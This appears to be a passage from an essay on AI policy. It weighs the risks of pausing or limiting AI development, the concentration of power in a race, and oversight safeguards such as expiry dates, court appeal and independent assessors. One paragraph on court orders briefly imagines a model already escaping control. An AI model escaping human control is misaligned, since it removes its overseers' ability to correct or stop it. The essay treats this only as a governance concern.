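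Fear of authoritarian rule is a strong argument against restraint that gives up the lead to a rival. It is weaker against a moderate domestic limit, as long as the rival would take longer to catch up than the delay lasts, and it is a weak argument against an agreement that both sides keep.

Carlsmith also discusses a strategy Amodei proposed in 2024. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. The coalition could keep authoritarian states from dominating AI, but it would hold enormous power. Carlsmith worries about such military dominance even when democracies hold it. The coalition would protect freedom only as long as voters and courts could still restrain its leaders.

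### Backlash and permanent restraint

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people who worried about AI became the most prominent. They called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which he thinks made a backlash inevitable. That link is hard to test, because companies with money at stake and officials worried about China would probably have opposed restrictions anyway.

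Better evidence has not ended the opposition. After the Hugging Face incident, Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic received Amodei's November proposals coldly. Polling suggests that the public is more receptive, but voters might turn against a slowdown if it took away useful products without making dangerous ones safer.

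Restraint could also last too long. Carlsmith notes that some advocates would require something like a formal proof of safety, or overwhelming agreement, before development resumed. This can be too strict even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Suppose research has reduced the risk of extinction from AI to 1 percent and cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Reaching 0.01 percent would take another 44 years. If other causes carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, their combined risk over that time is 4.3 percent. If superintelligence would end those other dangers, waiting would make extinction about four times as likely as launching when the AI risk was 1 percent.

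MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes that presumably cover a decision to lift the limits, so a halt could also be hard to end. A country that benefited from the halt could keep it going after the evidence had changed. The other country could leave the treaty, but that might restart the race.

Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and doubts a permanent ban would hold. A pause should therefore start with a stated test for ending it, one that developers could realistically pass and that accounts for the dangers of waiting.

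### Power in an unrestrained race

Unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power. The first company to automate its research could turn a small lead into a very large one. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a company three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished. The best open-weight model now trails the best public closed one by about three months.

Followers could close some of the gap by copying the leader's models, but only if the leader released them or failed to protect them. The leader could also use its AI to win customers, buy more chips or break into rivals' systems. Its executives would hold this power without having been elected, and a government that feared them might seize the project and take the power for itself.

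In a slower takeoff, a follower three months behind would be closer to the leader in capability. Carlsmith adds that slowing down could give countries more time to adapt their checks and balances. But a slowdown that applied only to the followers, or that the leader secretly ignored, would concentrate power further.

The danger of control depends heavily on its form. A published limit on every large developer seems less dangerous than a race that one company could win, because the limit leaves several companies in place and does not let officials choose who may use AI. A merged international project could concentrate as much power as the race would, so it needs a much stronger justification.

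### Safeguards on the people in control

To reduce the risk of abuse, Carlsmith suggests several independent oversight bodies, expiry dates and transparency requirements. Governments and companies have already tried some safeguards of this kind, though mostly for other technologies:

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent | American surveillance laws; missile inspections that ended after 13 years |
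| Published criteria | Arbitrary or political decisions | Thresholds in California's SB 53; not the June 2026 order |
| Appeal to a court | Unjustified orders | Ordinary American regulation |
| Several independent assessors | One biased assessor deciding alone | OpenAI's four embedded assessors, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Shared benefits | A few countries or companies keeping the gains | Peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
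| Legislative consent to major government uses of AI | Leaders replacing staff who might refuse orders | Senate confirmation of senior officials; not yet for AI |

Expiry dates work only if legislators are willing to let a power lapse. In 2008, Congress put an expiry date on the main American law for intercepting foreigners' communications, then renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But it let a separate power to collect business records lapse in 2020. A limit on AI should also loosen in steps, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities from progress that built up under the limit.

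The right to go to court can conflict with the need to act quickly. Anthropic's draft, which requires a court order before a model can be blocked, would have prevented something like the June suspension, but it could be too slow to stop a model that was already escaping control. A reasonable compromise would let an agency block a model immediately for 14 days, the usual limit for a restraining order that a US federal court issues without hearing the other side. The agency would have to publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details, and persuade a judge to extend the order. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June unless a judge had extended it.

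Using several assessors helps less if they share weaknesses. If each of three assessors had a one in five chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others, a majority would do so about 10 percent of the time. But Karpf points out that AI safety is a very small world, so real assessors are not fully independent. They may know one another and hope for jobs at the same companies. A regulator could choose the assessors and pay them from a levy on the industry, which would weaken the companies' influence over them but strengthen the government's.

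Sharing the benefits is the least developed of these safeguards. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and capital accounts for people whom AI disrupts economically. Those measures might help Americans, but they offer nothing to a country that a treaty forbids from building its own frontier models. Unless that country receives a credible promise of medicines, cheap access to AI or a share of the income, its government could reasonably see the treaty as a two-member cartel.

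Even if private AI development is well controlled, an executive that depends on AI might have few human officials left who could refuse an unlawful order. LawAI's proposal for legislative consent would require Congress to approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate approves senior officials. Congress would need to adopt this rule before the executive became that dependent.
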